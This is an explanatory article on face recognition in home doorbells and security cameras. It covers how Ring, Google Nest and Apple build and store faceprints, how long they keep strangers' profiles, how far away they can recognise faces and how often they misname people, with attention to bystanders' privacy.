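# Home security cameras with face recognition and the people they record without consent

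## Who home cameras record without asking

A connected home camera is a small internet-linked video camera that a household mounts inside or outside the home and can watch from a phone anywhere. A video doorbell is a doorbell with the same kind of camera built in. It films whoever comes to the door, alerts the owner's phone and lets the owner and visitor talk. When something moves in front of them, most models save a clip to a memory card in the camera or to the manufacturer's servers.

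The owner, meaning the person who controls the camera and its account, can see the door from anywhere. Ring, Amazon's doorbell brand, argued in *Introducing Familiar Faces* (2025) that relatives, friends and delivery drivers come and go all day and are hard to keep track of from another room or from work. When Amazon announced Familiar Faces in Britain, it gave the example of a parent who learns at once that a teenager is home from school. Cameras have more uses indoors. *Bystander Privacy in Smart Homes* (Saqib, He and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring babies and domestic workers and caring for elderly people among the reasons households install smart devices.

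Nearly all of these uses involve filming bystanders, people whom a home camera records but who did not choose, install or configure it. Much of this recording is incidental capture, in which the camera records or analyses someone who was not the reason the owner installed it, such as a woman walking her dog past a doorbell camera.

### Detecting a person and recognising one

Home cameras differ in how much their software detects about a passer-by such as a dog walker. Motion detection, the crudest method, reacts to change in the scene, so a cat or a swaying branch can set it off as easily as a burglar. Person detection sorts the cause into a category. Google's *The security camera that outsmarts other security cameras*, an announcement for one of its Nest models, describes this as telling "a person from a thing", and newer cameras also detect pets, vehicles and packages. The camera identifies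 only the category, so two different couriers produce the same alert. Face detection is narrower and finds that a face is present without identifying whose it is.

Face recognition software tries to identify a person by comparing their face with stored faces. A model computes a list of numbers, called a faceprint, from the face image, and the software compares it with the faceprints in the owner's library of profiles. Each profile contains a faceprint and its images, with or without a name.

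The alerts an owner receives show the difference between detection and recognition. According to Ring's *Familiar Faces*, the help page for its recognition feature, a person whom the owner has named triggers an alert such as "Chris at Front Door", while a clear face without a name triggers "New Face at Front Door". Someone too far away, badly lit or turned aside triggers a generic Person alert, which is detection without recognition. Owners can mute the alerts for Chris, but the system still recognises Chris and files the clip under that name.

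Ring's "New Face" alert matters most to strangers. Once an owner turns the feature on, Ring adds anyone whose face is close and clear enough to a tab of unnamed faces in the library. The owner can add a name later, but Ring creates the profile automatically. Software can identify a face as new only by comparing it with the faces it already holds, so a setting that an owner turns on to hear about friends also applies to everyone else who comes close enough to the camera.

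Ring leaves face recognition off until the account owner turns it on, so many of its doorbells detect people without recognising them. Passers-by cannot tell by looking at a doorbell whether it is using face recognition.

Cameras can use more than the face to recognise people. Google's *Learn about familiar face detection*, its current help page for Nest cameras, says the system also uses signals such as body size and clothing colour when a face is not visible. The camera may therefore still identify a visitor who turns away. *Google Home cameras will soon recognise you through your fashion sense* (Hall, 2026) reported in June 2026 that this change was coming.

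### How recognition reached the front door

Home cameras with face recognition predate the current argument about doorbells. In January 2015 the French electronics company Netatmo showed an indoor camera called Welcome at the CES trade fair, as MacRumors (2015) reported. Netatmo described it as the first smart home camera with face recognition, and later sold it for £199. The camera sent the names of family members to the owner's phone and alerted the owner when it could not match a face. Two of its design choices still look careful. Owners could set the camera not to store footage of particular people it recognised, and both the video and the identification data stayed on a card inside the camera.

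Nest, a smart home company under Google's parent Alphabet, followed with the Nest Cam IQ, which Fortune (2017) covered on 31 May. The camera came with general alerts about people, but alerts that named them required a Nest Aware subscription, which started at $10 a month. Ring similarly sells recognition as part of a paid plan today, so many owners can lose it by cancelling their subscription.

Apple's smart home platform, then known as HomeKit, had face recognition by about the end of 2020. This date is an estimate based on an undated Logitech announcement of a HomeKit doorbell, which described Apple's HomePod mini, a speaker from late 2020, as new. The platform could identify recent visitors and people the owner had tagged in a personal photo library, so it might recognize a friend the first time they came to the door.

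Ring was late to add face recognition. It announced its version, Familiar Faces, in September 2025 and began the American rollout on 9 December. Jungco (2025) reported the next day, in *Amazon's Ring Adds Facial Recognition, Raising Privacy Questions*, that privacy campaigners and a US senator had objected. At launch the feature required a 2K or 4K Ring camera, but Ring now also lists a range of 1080p models, some of them several generations old. An owner can therefore turn on recognition in a doorbell that has been by the same door for years, and nobody outside the house can see that the setting has changed. Amazon has since brought the feature to Britain, and Ring offers it in most of Canada. Blink, another Amazon camera brand, has a similar feature, which Blink's *AI Feature* help page calls Known Faces.

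The newest product line is the Apple Home Collection, which Apple announced on 13 October 2026. Its four LG cameras, one of them a video doorbell, recognise "familiar faces" when the household also has an Apple hub such as a HomePod, according to the announcement reproduced in MacDailyNews' *Apple unveils Apple Home Collection, a new lineup of smart home accessories* (2026). Apple designed the range with its partners, but LG and Schneider Electric make the devices, according to TechRadar's *Apple Home is getting a new doorbell, cameras, and smart lock*. AppleInsider's *First Apple Home Collection devices can now be ordered* (2026) reports that three of the LG cameras went on pre-order in November for delivery in December.

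Over the same decade, the companies chose different places to store face data. Netatmo kept it on a card in the camera, whereas Ring encrypts its profiles and stores them in the cloud. Where the data is stored affects who might get access to it, and so how it might leak. In discussions of home cameras, "data leakage" means personal information reaching people who should not have it, rather than the machine learning sense of test data contaminating a model's training.

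The number of homes with one of these cameras is less clear than the product history. Saqib and colleagues call the adoption of smart home devices widespread but don't count households. Logitech says in its announcement that HomeKit's video service is available on more than a billion active Apple devices, but those are phones and tablets. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 apps from companies in mainland China and found that 36 could operate cameras. Cameras are evidently a normal part of what these companies support, but the app counts don't show how many homes have one, let alone how many owners have switched on face recognition.

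### Three groups of bystanders

In their review of earlier research, Saqib and colleagues sort the people these cameras record into three groups, based on their relationship to the household and how often they encounter the camera.

| Group | Who belongs to it | Contact with the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting | Friends and relatives, cleaners and babysitters who live elsewhere, holiday-let guests, couriers, tradespeople, campaigners | Short or occasional |
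| Live-in | Partners, housemates, children, long-term tenants, live-in nannies and carers | Daily |
| Uninvolved | Neighbours on their own property, passers-by | No dealings with the household at the time |

Nannies are visiting bystanders if they go home at night and live-in bystanders if they sleep in the house, where an indoor camera may record their time off as well as their working hours. People also move between groups during the day. A neighbour who walks past in the morning is uninvolved, but becomes a visitor if they ring the doorbell that evening. Someone who owns a doorbell camera is also a bystander to the one across the road.

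Each household films a courier for only a few seconds, but a courier visits many households. *Your Face on File* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog essay, quotes Amazon as saying that its drivers typically make at least 150 stops a day. If one door in five had a camera, a share assumed only for illustration, 150 stops would expose a driver to 30 cameras, each owned by someone the driver has no other connection to.

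Saqib and colleagues define a bystander as anyone whom a device affects and who has no active say over its privacy settings or data collection. By this definition, a husband or a teenage daughter can be a bystander in their own home. On Ring, for example, other members of a household can be "Shared Users", who see the names in alerts but cannot manage the recognition feature. They are bystanders even though they can watch other people through the camera. Saqib and colleagues note that Pierce and colleagues use the word only for people who do not use the device at all, which would exclude the husband if he ever opened the app. The broader definition is more useful for cameras, because being able to view the footage does not let a person stop the recording.

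Passers-by and neighbours are in the weakest position to question or avoid a home camera. A guest can ask the host about it, and a cleaner can raise it, even if it is awkward. A passer-by does not know whom to ask and has gone by the time the clip is saved. A neighbour knows whom to ask, but if the camera's view takes in their garden, they cannot avoid it by walking another way.

### When someone is the reason for the camera

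Some people are recorded because the camera's owner wants to watch them. Parents install cameras to check on nannies, landlords to watch tenants, and abusive partners to follow someone from room to room. Researchers disagree about how to classify the people being watched. Saqib and colleagues treat "target of surveillance" as a role that anyone can hold in addition to another, so a nanny is both a target and a live-in or visiting bystander. They report that Pierce and colleagues treat targets as a separate category.

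Under either scheme, the nanny is more than a bystander, for practical reasons. When a camera records someone incidentally, the owner and the person recorded can often both get what they want. Someone who bought a doorbell camera to watch for parcels can tilt it away from the neighbour's window and still see the parcels. But when the owner installed the camera to record a particular person, any measure that protects that person from being recorded defeats its purpose. The owner is also far more likely to watch the footage, and often has power over the person in it, as an employer or landlord does.

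Parents may put a camera over a cot only to watch the baby, but it also records everything the nanny does in the room. If they start reviewing the clips to judge the nanny's work, they are using the camera to monitor the nanny as well. Saqib and colleagues found reports of this kind of spillover, in which people who were not the target of the monitoring had their data misused.

Face recognition makes it easier for owners to monitor particular workers who come to the door. Ring suggests regular delivery drivers as people an owner might add to the face library, and Amazon's British announcement mentions the dog walker and the babysitter. The owner may have installed the doorbell because of parcels, but naming the regular courier sets it to identify that person and tell the owner when they call. The owner can also filter the history to see every recorded visit by that courier.

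### An example doorbell

Numbers make the proportions easier to see. Take an invented doorbell, which represents no real product or street:

- It is a 4K video doorbell beside the front door of a terraced house, 2 m from the pavement.
- Each day 200 people walk past and 8 people call at the door.
- Its library holds 50 stored profiles.

Ring also allows a maximum of fifty. Each day, the camera could film people walking past 200 times and coming to the door 8 times, so callers account for just under 4% of the total. Over a year, that comes to 73,000 passes and 2,920 calls, although many of the passes will be by the same people walking to the same bus stop.

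The library is too small to cover everyone who passes. If the 200 passers-by on a given day are all different people, at least 150 of them have no profile, even in the implausible case that all 50 profiles belong to passers-by. Whether the camera films them all depends on its settings and angle, but they are the people most likely to come into view and least likely to have any business with the house. Researchers have also studied them least. In Saqib and colleagues' framework, 23 papers deal with familiar guests and two with passers-by.

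## Following a stranger's face through the recognition system

Suppose a courier delivers to the house with the example doorbell every Tuesday, starting today, and the owner has turned on face recognition. As the courier comes up the path, the picture changes enough to trigger motion detection, and the camera starts recording a clip. A person detector then searches the frames for a human figure. If it finds none, as when a fox sets off the camera, the process normally stops.

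Next, a face detector looks for a face on the figure and marks its position. It may not find a usable one if the courier is looking down at the parcel or wearing a motorcycle helmet. A Ring owner would then get only the generic Person alert. According to the iOS 16 edition of Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, people in face masks do not appear in the list of recent visitors that an owner can name.

If the face is clear, the software aligns it. It finds points such as the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth, then rotates and resizes the image so that these points are in roughly the same place every time. Otherwise, a tilted head could spoil the later comparison. A model then turns the aligned face into a faceprint.

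Developers train the model on photographs of many people, adjusting it until two pictures of the same person produce similar lists of numbers and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. The trained model works on almost any clear face, including faces that were not in its training data, so it can compute the courier's faceprint on the first visit, before the owner has added the courier to the system.

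Ring, Google and Apple do not explain their scoring rules in their pages for owners. Soliom, another camera maker, describes the order of events more clearly in its *Face Recognition Privacy Notice*. Its system compares the new facial template with the profiles on the owner's account and labels the face "Unknown Face" if none matches. The arithmetic below is a common way to make that comparison.

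### How the software decides that someone is new

Call the aligned face image *x* and the model *f*. The model's output, *f(x)*, is a vector, meaning an ordered list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. The system scales every vector to a length of exactly 1, so only the arrow's direction carries information. Each profile *i* in the library has a stored vector *pᵢ*, also of length 1. The score for that profile is the dot product of the two vectors:

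*sᵢ = f(x) · pᵢ*

The system computes a dot product by multiplying the first number in one list by the first number in the other, doing the same for each later pair, and adding up the results. For vectors of length 1, this gives the cosine of the angle between them, so two identical faceprints score 1 and two at right angles score 0. The system picks the profile with the highest score and names that person if the score reaches the match threshold. Otherwise it treats the face as new.

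Real faceprints usually contain hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the method. Suppose a library has two profiles, A at (0.6, 0.8, 0) and B at (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the threshold for a match is 0.7. A visitor's faceprint is (0.8, 0.6, 0). Its score with A is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96, which is above the threshold, so the owner gets an alert with A's name.

The courier's faceprint is (0.6, 0, 0.8). It scores 0.36 with A and 0.64 with B. Neither score reaches 0.7, so the system saves the courier as a new face, C. The next Tuesday, the light is different and the faceprint changes slightly, to (0.8, 0, 0.6).

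| Who is at the door | Score with A | Score with B | Score with C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | 0.96 | 0.36 | No profile yet | Named as A |
| Courier, first Tuesday | 0.36 | 0.64 | No profile yet | New face, saved as C |
| Courier, second Tuesday | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.96 | Recognised as C, still unnamed |

The courier's first result depends heavily on the threshold. If the threshold had been 0.6 instead of 0.7, the score of 0.64 with B would have produced a false match, and the owner would have received an alert with B's name. Testing can measure how often real cameras make this mistake.

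A system that compares faces this way has to compute a stranger's faceprint to determine that the person is a stranger. The scores of 0.36 and 0.64 are the only evidence that the courier is neither A nor B, and both are computed from the courier's face. The software cannot limit faceprinting to the owner's friends, because it has to compare faceprints to identify them.

The system could, however, discard the courier's faceprint as soon as both scores fell short and still tell the owner that someone unfamiliar was at the door. It would lose the third row of the table, because without a stored C it could not connect the second Tuesday with the first. A company that wants to offer owners a list of recurring strangers to name has to save something about those strangers first.

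### Where Ring, Google and Apple do the work

Ring and Google explain their systems mainly on help pages for owners. Apple's *HomeKit camera security* gives a more technical account. The companies differ on where the data goes, and Google does not answer one of the main questions.

| | Ring | Google Nest | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the comparison runs | Amazon's cloud | Not stated on the help page | A HomePod or Apple TV in the home |
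| Where profiles are kept | Cloud, encrypted | Newer cameras: inside the camera. Older cameras: cloud, encrypted | iCloud, end-to-end encrypted |
| What happens to unnamed faces | Ring deletes them after 30 days without recognition | The app lists them under "New faces", with no stated expiry | The app lists them under "Recent", with no stated expiry |

Amazon described Ring's processing most directly in written answers to questions that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, had sent before the launch. It wrote that Familiar Faces "happens in the cloud, not on the device", so the courier's image goes to Amazon's servers before the owner can say whose face it is. Amazon said it protects the data with encryption in storage and in transit, access controls and "database isolation". Familiar Faces does not work with Ring's optional end-to-end encryption, probably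 because a server cannot compute a faceprint from video it cannot decrypt.

The EFF also asked whether Amazon uses the face data for anything else, including training its recognition software. Amazon said that Ring does not use biometric data from Familiar Faces to train models. In a letter of 21 November to Senator Edward Markey, who had also questioned the company, Amazon (2025) made an exception for limited data sets from people who had expressly agreed, for example in beta trials. The letter's promise is also limited to the biometric data of Ring's "customers", and the courier is not a customer at this door. The answer to the EFF has no such limit, so it protects the courier better.

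Amazon avoided some of the EFF's other questions. When asked to promise that the feature would always be off by default, it replied that customers can choose whether to turn it on. When asked whether Ring would seek consent from anyone besides the camera's owner, it referred to its previous answer, that it expects customers to follow the law and shows them a reminder in the app.

In its last question, the EFF asked whether Ring could identify every camera that had detected a particular person if police compelled it to, and whether Amazon had discussed this with police. Amazon answered "No" without explanation. The limit more likely comes from how Amazon separates and searches its databases, which the company could change, than from the mathematics. If one model produces all of Ring's faceprints, checking a face against a thousand households' libraries uses the same calculation, a dot product,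 as checking it against one.

Where Nest stores face data depends on the camera's age. Google says that newer models, which owners set up in the Google Home app, store it in internal memory that nobody can remove or access. Earlier models, set up in the older Nest app, store it encrypted in the cloud, and Google says it does not access this data. Walmart's onn cameras also store face data in the cloud, according to the same Google page.

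Even if a camera stores face data, the comparison may happen elsewhere. Google says its newer cameras use the cloud "for cleanup" but does not explain what that involves. It also says that Nest cameras in one home share a face library, but not how data stored in one camera reaches another. When the Nest Hub Max, a smart display with a built-in camera, was a current product, a Google spokesperson said that familiar face detection relied partly on cloud processing on every Nest camera that had it, according to The Ambient's *We took our privacy concerns to Google*. That may no longer be true of the newer models.

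The home's cameras share a face library, so once the front doorbell has added the courier's face, a Nest camera at the back door can recognise it on the courier's first visit there. Every member of the home in Google's app, except children under 13 (or the local equivalent), can open the library and may be able to sort the faces in it.

Amazon and Google now face lawsuits over these features. SmarterArticles, citing CNET, reports that their main reassurance is that face data stays on the device. According to the companies' own documents, newer Nest cameras store face data on the device, but older Nest models, onn cameras and all Ring cameras do not.

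Apple gives the clearest account of the three. When an Apple-compatible camera detects motion, it sends the clip over an encrypted local connection to a home hub, either a HomePod speaker or an Apple TV box. The hub decrypts the video, analyses the frames and compares any faces with the household's stored face data. If it finds a significant event, it encrypts the clip again with a new random key and uploads it to iCloud. Apple stores the names, face images and keys there under end-to-end encryption, so it cannot view the image it holds of the courier's face. *Apple Home Collection* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the October announcement, in which Apple says the new LG cameras are also end-to-end encrypted.

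An owner of Apple's system can exclude their photo library from face recognition, use it only for their own alerts, or let everyone in the home see names from it. A courier is unlikely to be in anyone's family photos, so the face images for this profile would come from the doorbell's earlier recordings. According to a newer edition of Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, a home with more cameras than its hubs can handle may record some clips without analysing them.

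Local analysis and end-to-end encryption reduce what Apple and outsiders can learn about the courier, but not what the owner can learn. The hub still computes data from the courier's face to classify it, and the owner still sees the result in the app.

### How long the courier stays in the library

Amazon has given three accounts of what happens to an unnamed face on a Ring camera. It told the EFF that Ring removes unnamed profiles if the person "isn't seen again" within the owner's video storage period, which runs from 30 to 180 days. It told Senator Markey that Ring removes them "after 30 days". According to Ring's current help page, Ring deletes a New Face if it does not recognise that face again within 30 days. This account is the most recent and specific, so it is the most reliable of the three.

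Because the rule on the help page includes the word "again", each new recognition of the courier's unnamed face restarts the 30-day count, although the letter to Markey reads as though such a face is kept for 30 days at most. If the first delivery is on day 0, deletion is set for day 30. When the courier returns on day 7 and the system recognises the face, deletion moves to day 37, and the next weekly visit moves it to day 44. After a year of Tuesday deliveries, the visit on day 364 moves deletion to day 394. The profile will not expire as long as the courier keeps coming and the system keeps recognising the face.

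If the courier goes on holiday and misses three Tuesdays in a row, the gap between visits is 28 days and Ring keeps the profile. A fourth missed week makes the gap 35 days, so Ring deletes the profile on day 30 and creates a new one when the courier returns. Someone who reads the meter every three months would have a profile only for the 30 days after each visit. The rule works reasonably well for people who come once, but worst for people whose jobs bring them back to the same doors.

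This assumes that the camera recognises the courier each time. If the courier wore a helmet for a week, those visits would not restart the count, and a poor view of the face might lead the software to save the same person twice. Ring evidently expects duplicates, since it explains how to merge them. The owner gives the new face the same name as an existing profile. Naming a face also changes how long Ring keeps the data.

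The 30-day limit applies only to unnamed faces. Amazon told Markey that once the owner names a face, Ring keeps the faceprint until the owner deletes it. The Record's *Lawmaker calls facial recognition on doorbell cameras a ‘privacy nightmare’* reported that this allows the data to be kept indefinitely. The owner doesn't need to know the courier's real name. Google and Apple both give "mail carrier" as an example of what an owner can enter.

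Ring's second time limit applies to the whole library. If an owner's cameras recognise nobody for 180 days, Ring deletes every profile, whether or not the owner still subscribes. A single recognition prevents this, so if the owner names the courier in January and the courier changes routes in February, the courier's profile will stay for as long as the doorbell keeps recognising the owner's children. In practice, the limit mostly affects libraries that are no longer in use, for instance because the owner turned the feature off or cancelled the plan. For up to six months after that, the owner can still open the profiles, and recognition can resume from them if the owner resubscribes.

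Unnamed faces appear to count towards Ring's 50-profile limit, since New Faces is one of the library's two tabs and Ring tells owners that deleting profiles makes room for new faces. If the example doorbell started with an empty library, and its 8 callers a day were all different people with clearly visible faces, the library would fill up on the seventh day. Ring then shows a "Library Full" message asking the owner to delete existing profiles. The limit applies only to how many people the library holds at once. When the library is full, the system still has to compute the next caller's faceprint to check whether that person is one of the 50.

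The owner can delete the courier's profile at any time. Ring says this permanently removes the profile, the recognition data and the images used for recognition, but does not mention the recorded clips, which have their own storage period. If the courier returns, Ring adds the face again as a New Face. A list of people to ignore would not fully solve this, because the system would need to store their faceprints to recognise them.

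Google and Apple give no comparable time limits for unnamed faces. In the Google Home app, the owner answers "Yes", "No" or "Not a person" for each new face. Google keeps the "Not a person" entries in a separate list, which in the older Nest app can include pets, paintings and the television. It does not say whether answering "No" deletes a stranger's face. According to Google's *Troubleshoot familiar face detection*, a face library may disappear because the owner let the subscription lapse or turned the feature off on every camera. If Google deletes the faces at that point, it clears them sooner than Ring does.

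Apple lets owners with a paid iCloud+ plan view the last 10 days of recorded activity. It does not say whether the faces in the "Recent" list disappear on the same schedule. Apple's technical description treats the face images as separate from the clips, so the 10-day limit may not apply to them.

### Descriptions that do not need a face

If the courier arrives in a helmet, face recognition may fail, but the owner can still receive a written description of the visit. In June 2025, Amazon introduced Video Descriptions for Ring, which uses a vision-language model to write a short account of the clip (Amazon, 2025). This type of model generates text from images. Amazon's examples include "A person is walking up the steps with a black dog" and "Two people are peering into a white car in the driveway."

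Amazon says it deliberately keeps the descriptions short, covering only the main subject and what that subject is doing. Its published examples mention actions, a dog and a car, but no clothes. Models of this kind can describe clothing just as easily, and a description such as "a person in a red jacket leaves a parcel by the door" would not require a faceprint. The feature is separate from Familiar Faces, so an owner who has decided against face recognition can still have a written, seemingly searchable history of what each visitor did. On a quiet street, "a person with a black dog" may be enough for the owner to identify the visitor.

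When face recognition and video descriptions are both on, the recognised person's name appears in the description. According to Ring's *Video Descriptions, Single Event Alert (beta) and Unusual Event Alert (beta)*, an owner who shares a clip also shares its description, and turning off video descriptions removes all the descriptions.

Mistakes in the text can affect the person it describes. Ring warns that descriptions may be wrong when the light is poor, someone is moving fast or several things are happening at once. Describing someone as "peering into a white car" rather than "standing beside a white car" suggests a motive, and a neighbour who receives the clip may read that description before watching the video. Ring says it has real-time guardrails to keep descriptions appropriate, but does not list what they block.

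The software can also use the text to sort events. Amazon's *Blink Introduces Single Event Alert* explains that Blink compares descriptions made within a short period to determine whether several motion events are part of the same activity. If the courier walks up, goes back to the van and returns with a second parcel, the owner may get one alert instead of three. Ring's Unusual Event Alert notifies the owner only when an event differs from recent motion patterns and types of activity, and the owner can read why the system marked it as unusual. Even if neither courier has a profile, a regular Tuesday delivery might soon stop producing alerts, while a replacement courier arriving late in the evening might trigger one.

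Google also uses clothing colour and body size to help identify people whose faces are hidden. Hall quotes Google calling these "non-biometric signals", but Google's help page now calls them "additional signals". Newer cameras store them in their own memory as part of the familiar face data. A courier who wears the same uniform every week gives the system a more consistent signal than someone who changes coats, but the uniform is weak evidence of which courier has come because many couriers wear it.

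Apple added written descriptions to its camera service with iOS 27, its 2026 iPhone software. HomeKit News' *Apple Intelligence and 4K Recording Come to the Home App* (2026) reports that this processing happens partly on the owner's iPhone or iPad and partly in the cloud, depending on the task. A household that chose Apple because the hub analyses faces at home may still send some clip data to a server for the descriptions. In its general guide to these AI features, Apple says its servers use such data only to fulfil the request, do not keep it afterwards and do not let the company access it. An iPhone user can export a report of the requests their phone sent to those servers in the past seven days.

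## Measuring how far the camera recognises people and how often it misnames them

How far away a camera can recognise someone depends largely on how many pixels cover the face. For a simple lens that keeps straight lines straight, the calculation is:

*face width in pixels = picture width in pixels × face width ÷ (2 × distance × tan(half the viewing angle))*

The part after the division sign, 2 × distance × tan(half the viewing angle), is the width of the scene in the picture at that distance. With a 90-degree view, the scene is 4 m wide at a distance of 2 m. A 1080p picture is 1,920 pixels wide, so each metre gets 480 pixels and a face 16 cm wide gets about 77. A 4K picture is twice as wide, at 3,840 pixels, so the same face gets about 77 pixels at 4 m.

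Ring's help page gives similar ranges of about 2 m for 1080p cameras and up to 3 to 4 m for 2K and 4K models, depending on conditions such as lighting. Before the launch, the EFF asked Ring for a maximum distance, and Ring (2025) replied only that it had focused on people close enough to the door to see and greet.

Real doorbell lenses are often wider than 90 degrees and distort the picture to fit more in. If a 150-degree lens spread its pixels evenly by angle, the face would be about 59 pixels wide in both cases instead of 77. Doubling the picture's width in pixels would still roughly double the range.

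In a personal essay, *how camera resolution and distance affects facial recognition accuracy (simplified analysis)*, Matsumoto (2025) applies the same geometry to face height. Drawing on published research, Matsumoto treats 112 pixels as a standard height for recognition, 80 as the point where performance drops noticeably, and anything under 40 as likely to fail. A face 77 pixels wide is about 96 pixels tall, which is between the 80- and 112-pixel marks.

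Matsumoto concludes that pedestrians 5 or 6 m from a Ring camera are probably too far away to be recognised. This is less certain than it sounds because Matsumoto's 4K example assumes a 90-degree vertical view, which requires a very wide lens. If the 90-degree view is horizontal, a face 5 m away is still 77 pixels tall. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025) found in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* that recognition was possible at 300 m with long lenses and people who cooperated. NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

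### Who on the pavement is also recognised

The example doorbell has a 4K camera 2 m from the pavement. At that distance, a face is about 154 pixels wide by the simple formula, twice what it would be at the edge of Ring's range. On the far side of a pavement 1.5 m wide, a face would still be 88 pixels wide, so distance alone would not keep anyone walking past this house from being recognised.

The angle of the face also protects passers-by. Ring says recognition works best when people walk straight towards the camera, and that people who walk across the view or move quickly are harder to recognise. With a 90-degree view, the doorbell covers 4 m of the near edge of the pavement. A pedestrian looking straight ahead enters the picture with their face turned 45 degrees from the camera and is in full profile when opposite the door. After that, the camera sees more and more of the back of their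 head. At a walking pace of 1.4 m a second, the first half of the crossing, the more useful one for recognition, lasts about a second and a half.

T3's hands-on review, *Ring's latest AI feature has completely changed the way I use my video doorbell*, found that a visitor had to be in clear view for a few seconds and that a passing glance was not enough. Another camera brand, eufy, says in *What is Facial Recognition* that its doorbell will probably recognise a visitor 2 to 3 m away who walks directly towards it with their head up, but not someone who approaches too far to one side.

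These are limits of current products, and better software could overcome some of them. *Face Recognition*, a talk by a NIST scientist (Grother, 2026), described searches for a 2004 portrait of the speaker among those of 12 million other people. A photograph with the head turned 90 degrees still brought up the right portrait first, with a high score. Photographs of one person are limited evidence, but they show that a profile view does not always prevent recognition.

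The EFF has argued that Amazon must run face recognition on every person who steps in front of the camera. That is correct for people who come up the path and show their face, as the courier did, but probably too strong for people who walk past. The doorbell may film all 200 passers-by and search each clip for a face, but many of them will never show it a usable one. A pedestrian might do so by glancing at the door or by walking towards the camera, for example at a house on a bend.

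Owners cannot tell from a generic Person alert whether the software computed a faceprint, because it may have computed a poor one and rejected it before sending the alert. Ring does not say which faces it discards before computing a faceprint.

### How often a stranger gets someone else's name

Let *p* be the false match rate, the chance that a stranger's faceprint reaches the match threshold when the software compares it with one particular profile. The chance that it does not is 1 − *p*. With 50 profiles, a stranger avoids a false match only if all 50 comparisons come out correctly, so the chance of at least one false match is:

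*1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰*

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the same formula for a library of any size. If *p* is 0.0001 (1 in 10,000), the result is about 0.5%. The table shows how quickly the result changes with *p*, both when the example doorbell clearly records the faces of 30 strangers a day and when it clearly records those of all 200 passers-by.

| False match rate per profile | Chance of a false match per stranger | With 30 strangers a day | With 200 strangers a day |
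|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 1.5 a day | 10 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 1 a week | 1 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 1 every 67 days | 1 every 10 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 1 every 22 months | 1 every 100 days |

None of these rates comes from a home camera. As Grother notes, Apple claims a false match rate of about 1 in a million for Face ID, but people unlocking a phone look straight at it from arm's length. A doorbell gets worse pictures and makes up to 50 comparisons for each face.

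The formula assumes that every stranger has the same chance of matching every profile and that the 50 comparisons are independent. Neither assumption is quite true. For example, someone who looks like the owner's brother is also more likely to look like the owner. But even if the comparisons are related, the chance of a false match cannot exceed 50 × *p*, which here is also 0.5%.

The first assumption matters more on a street where the same people pass every day. If the camera averages one false match a day, it may be misnaming a different person each time, or it may be misnaming the same neighbour every morning because they resemble a friend whose face is stored. The repeated error is more likely if the neighbour's face and the lighting change little from day to day.

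Three further assumptions concern the software:

- It searches once per visit. If it searched with several frames and accepted any match, a stranger would have more chances to be misnamed. If it combined the frames first, it might make fewer mistakes.
- It compares the face with each profile separately. NIST says most algorithms do, but a significant minority do not, and some of those keep the error rate steady as the library grows.
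- All 50 profiles have names. A false match with an unnamed profile would instead file two strangers together. Ring gives owners a way to remove photos from a profile that contains different people, so it evidently expects this to happen.

A company can reduce false matches by raising the match threshold, but the system then misses more true ones. In the earlier three-number example, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.97 would make the system less likely to give the courier B's name, but it would also fail to recognise the courier on the second Tuesday, when the score was 0.96. An owner cannot tell from a score how likely a match is to be right, and NIST warns against reading scores as probabilities.

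Owners can notice a miss more easily than a false match, because the alert for a false match shows a plausible name. The T3 reviewer appeared as "unknown" in their own library after putting their hair in a ponytail or their hood up, and the system sometimes created duplicate profiles.

### What NIST's tests can tell a doorbell owner

The best face recognition software is now very accurate. NIST's largest search test uses a library of 12 million people. In August 2026, the biometrics company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in all the tests with police mugshots, and that its errors in the visa and border test had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. But NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) cautioned that its low error rates came mostly from excellent pictures of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Doorbell cameras take pictures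 under less controlled conditions.

NIST's video tests are a closer comparison because they use footage of people who are not posing. Hom and colleagues compared the best software from 2015 with the best from 2024 on the same videos. The miss rate is the share of people in the library whom the software failed to identify.

| Video | People in the library | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
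|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate, webcam | 48,000 | 9% | 0% |
| Sports arena, consumer cameras | 480 | 24% | 3% |
| Airport concourse, professional cameras | 48,000 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space, professional and older cameras | 4,800 | 26% | 1% |
| News footage of celebrities | 935 | 62% | 20% |

NIST allowed a fixed number of false matches in each test, such as 10 in 600 minutes of public-space video. News footage remained the hardest, partly because celebrities, like people crossing a doorbell's view, often have their heads turned well away from the camera. Amazon, Google and Apple were not among the eleven developers in the 2024 round, so the results show what a doorbell company could achieve but don't measure those three companies' systems.

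Researchers disagree about how poor image quality affects false matches. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, generated artificial faces, degraded the images in five ways and searched for each face in a library of 167. Blur and low resolution caused many more misses, but false matches were most common when the pictures were close to their original quality. Cuellar et al. suggest that degradation removes chance resemblances between strangers as well as real resemblances between two pictures of the same person.

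Grother reports the opposite for very small faces. Comparisons involving an image of only 32 by 24 pixels produced high scores between different people, and false matches also rose as heads turned. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) reports that the wrong person was the top match in 4.5% of searches for white women when the picture had both sunglasses and blur. These studies used different software and different kinds of image damage, so both effects may be real. The safest response for a home camera is to refuse to identify a poor-quality face image. Ring does this by sending a generic alert, if the company sets its quality limit high enough.

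### Who gets the errors

In 2019, NIST found that false matches were more common for women, East Asian and African people, the old and the very young, with large differences between algorithms. Grother says most of the algorithms NIST has tested since then still show differences between groups. With one algorithm, about 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women produced a false match, compared with about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men. Those searches used a far larger library of faces than a doorbell does, so the gap between the groups is more relevant here than the rates.

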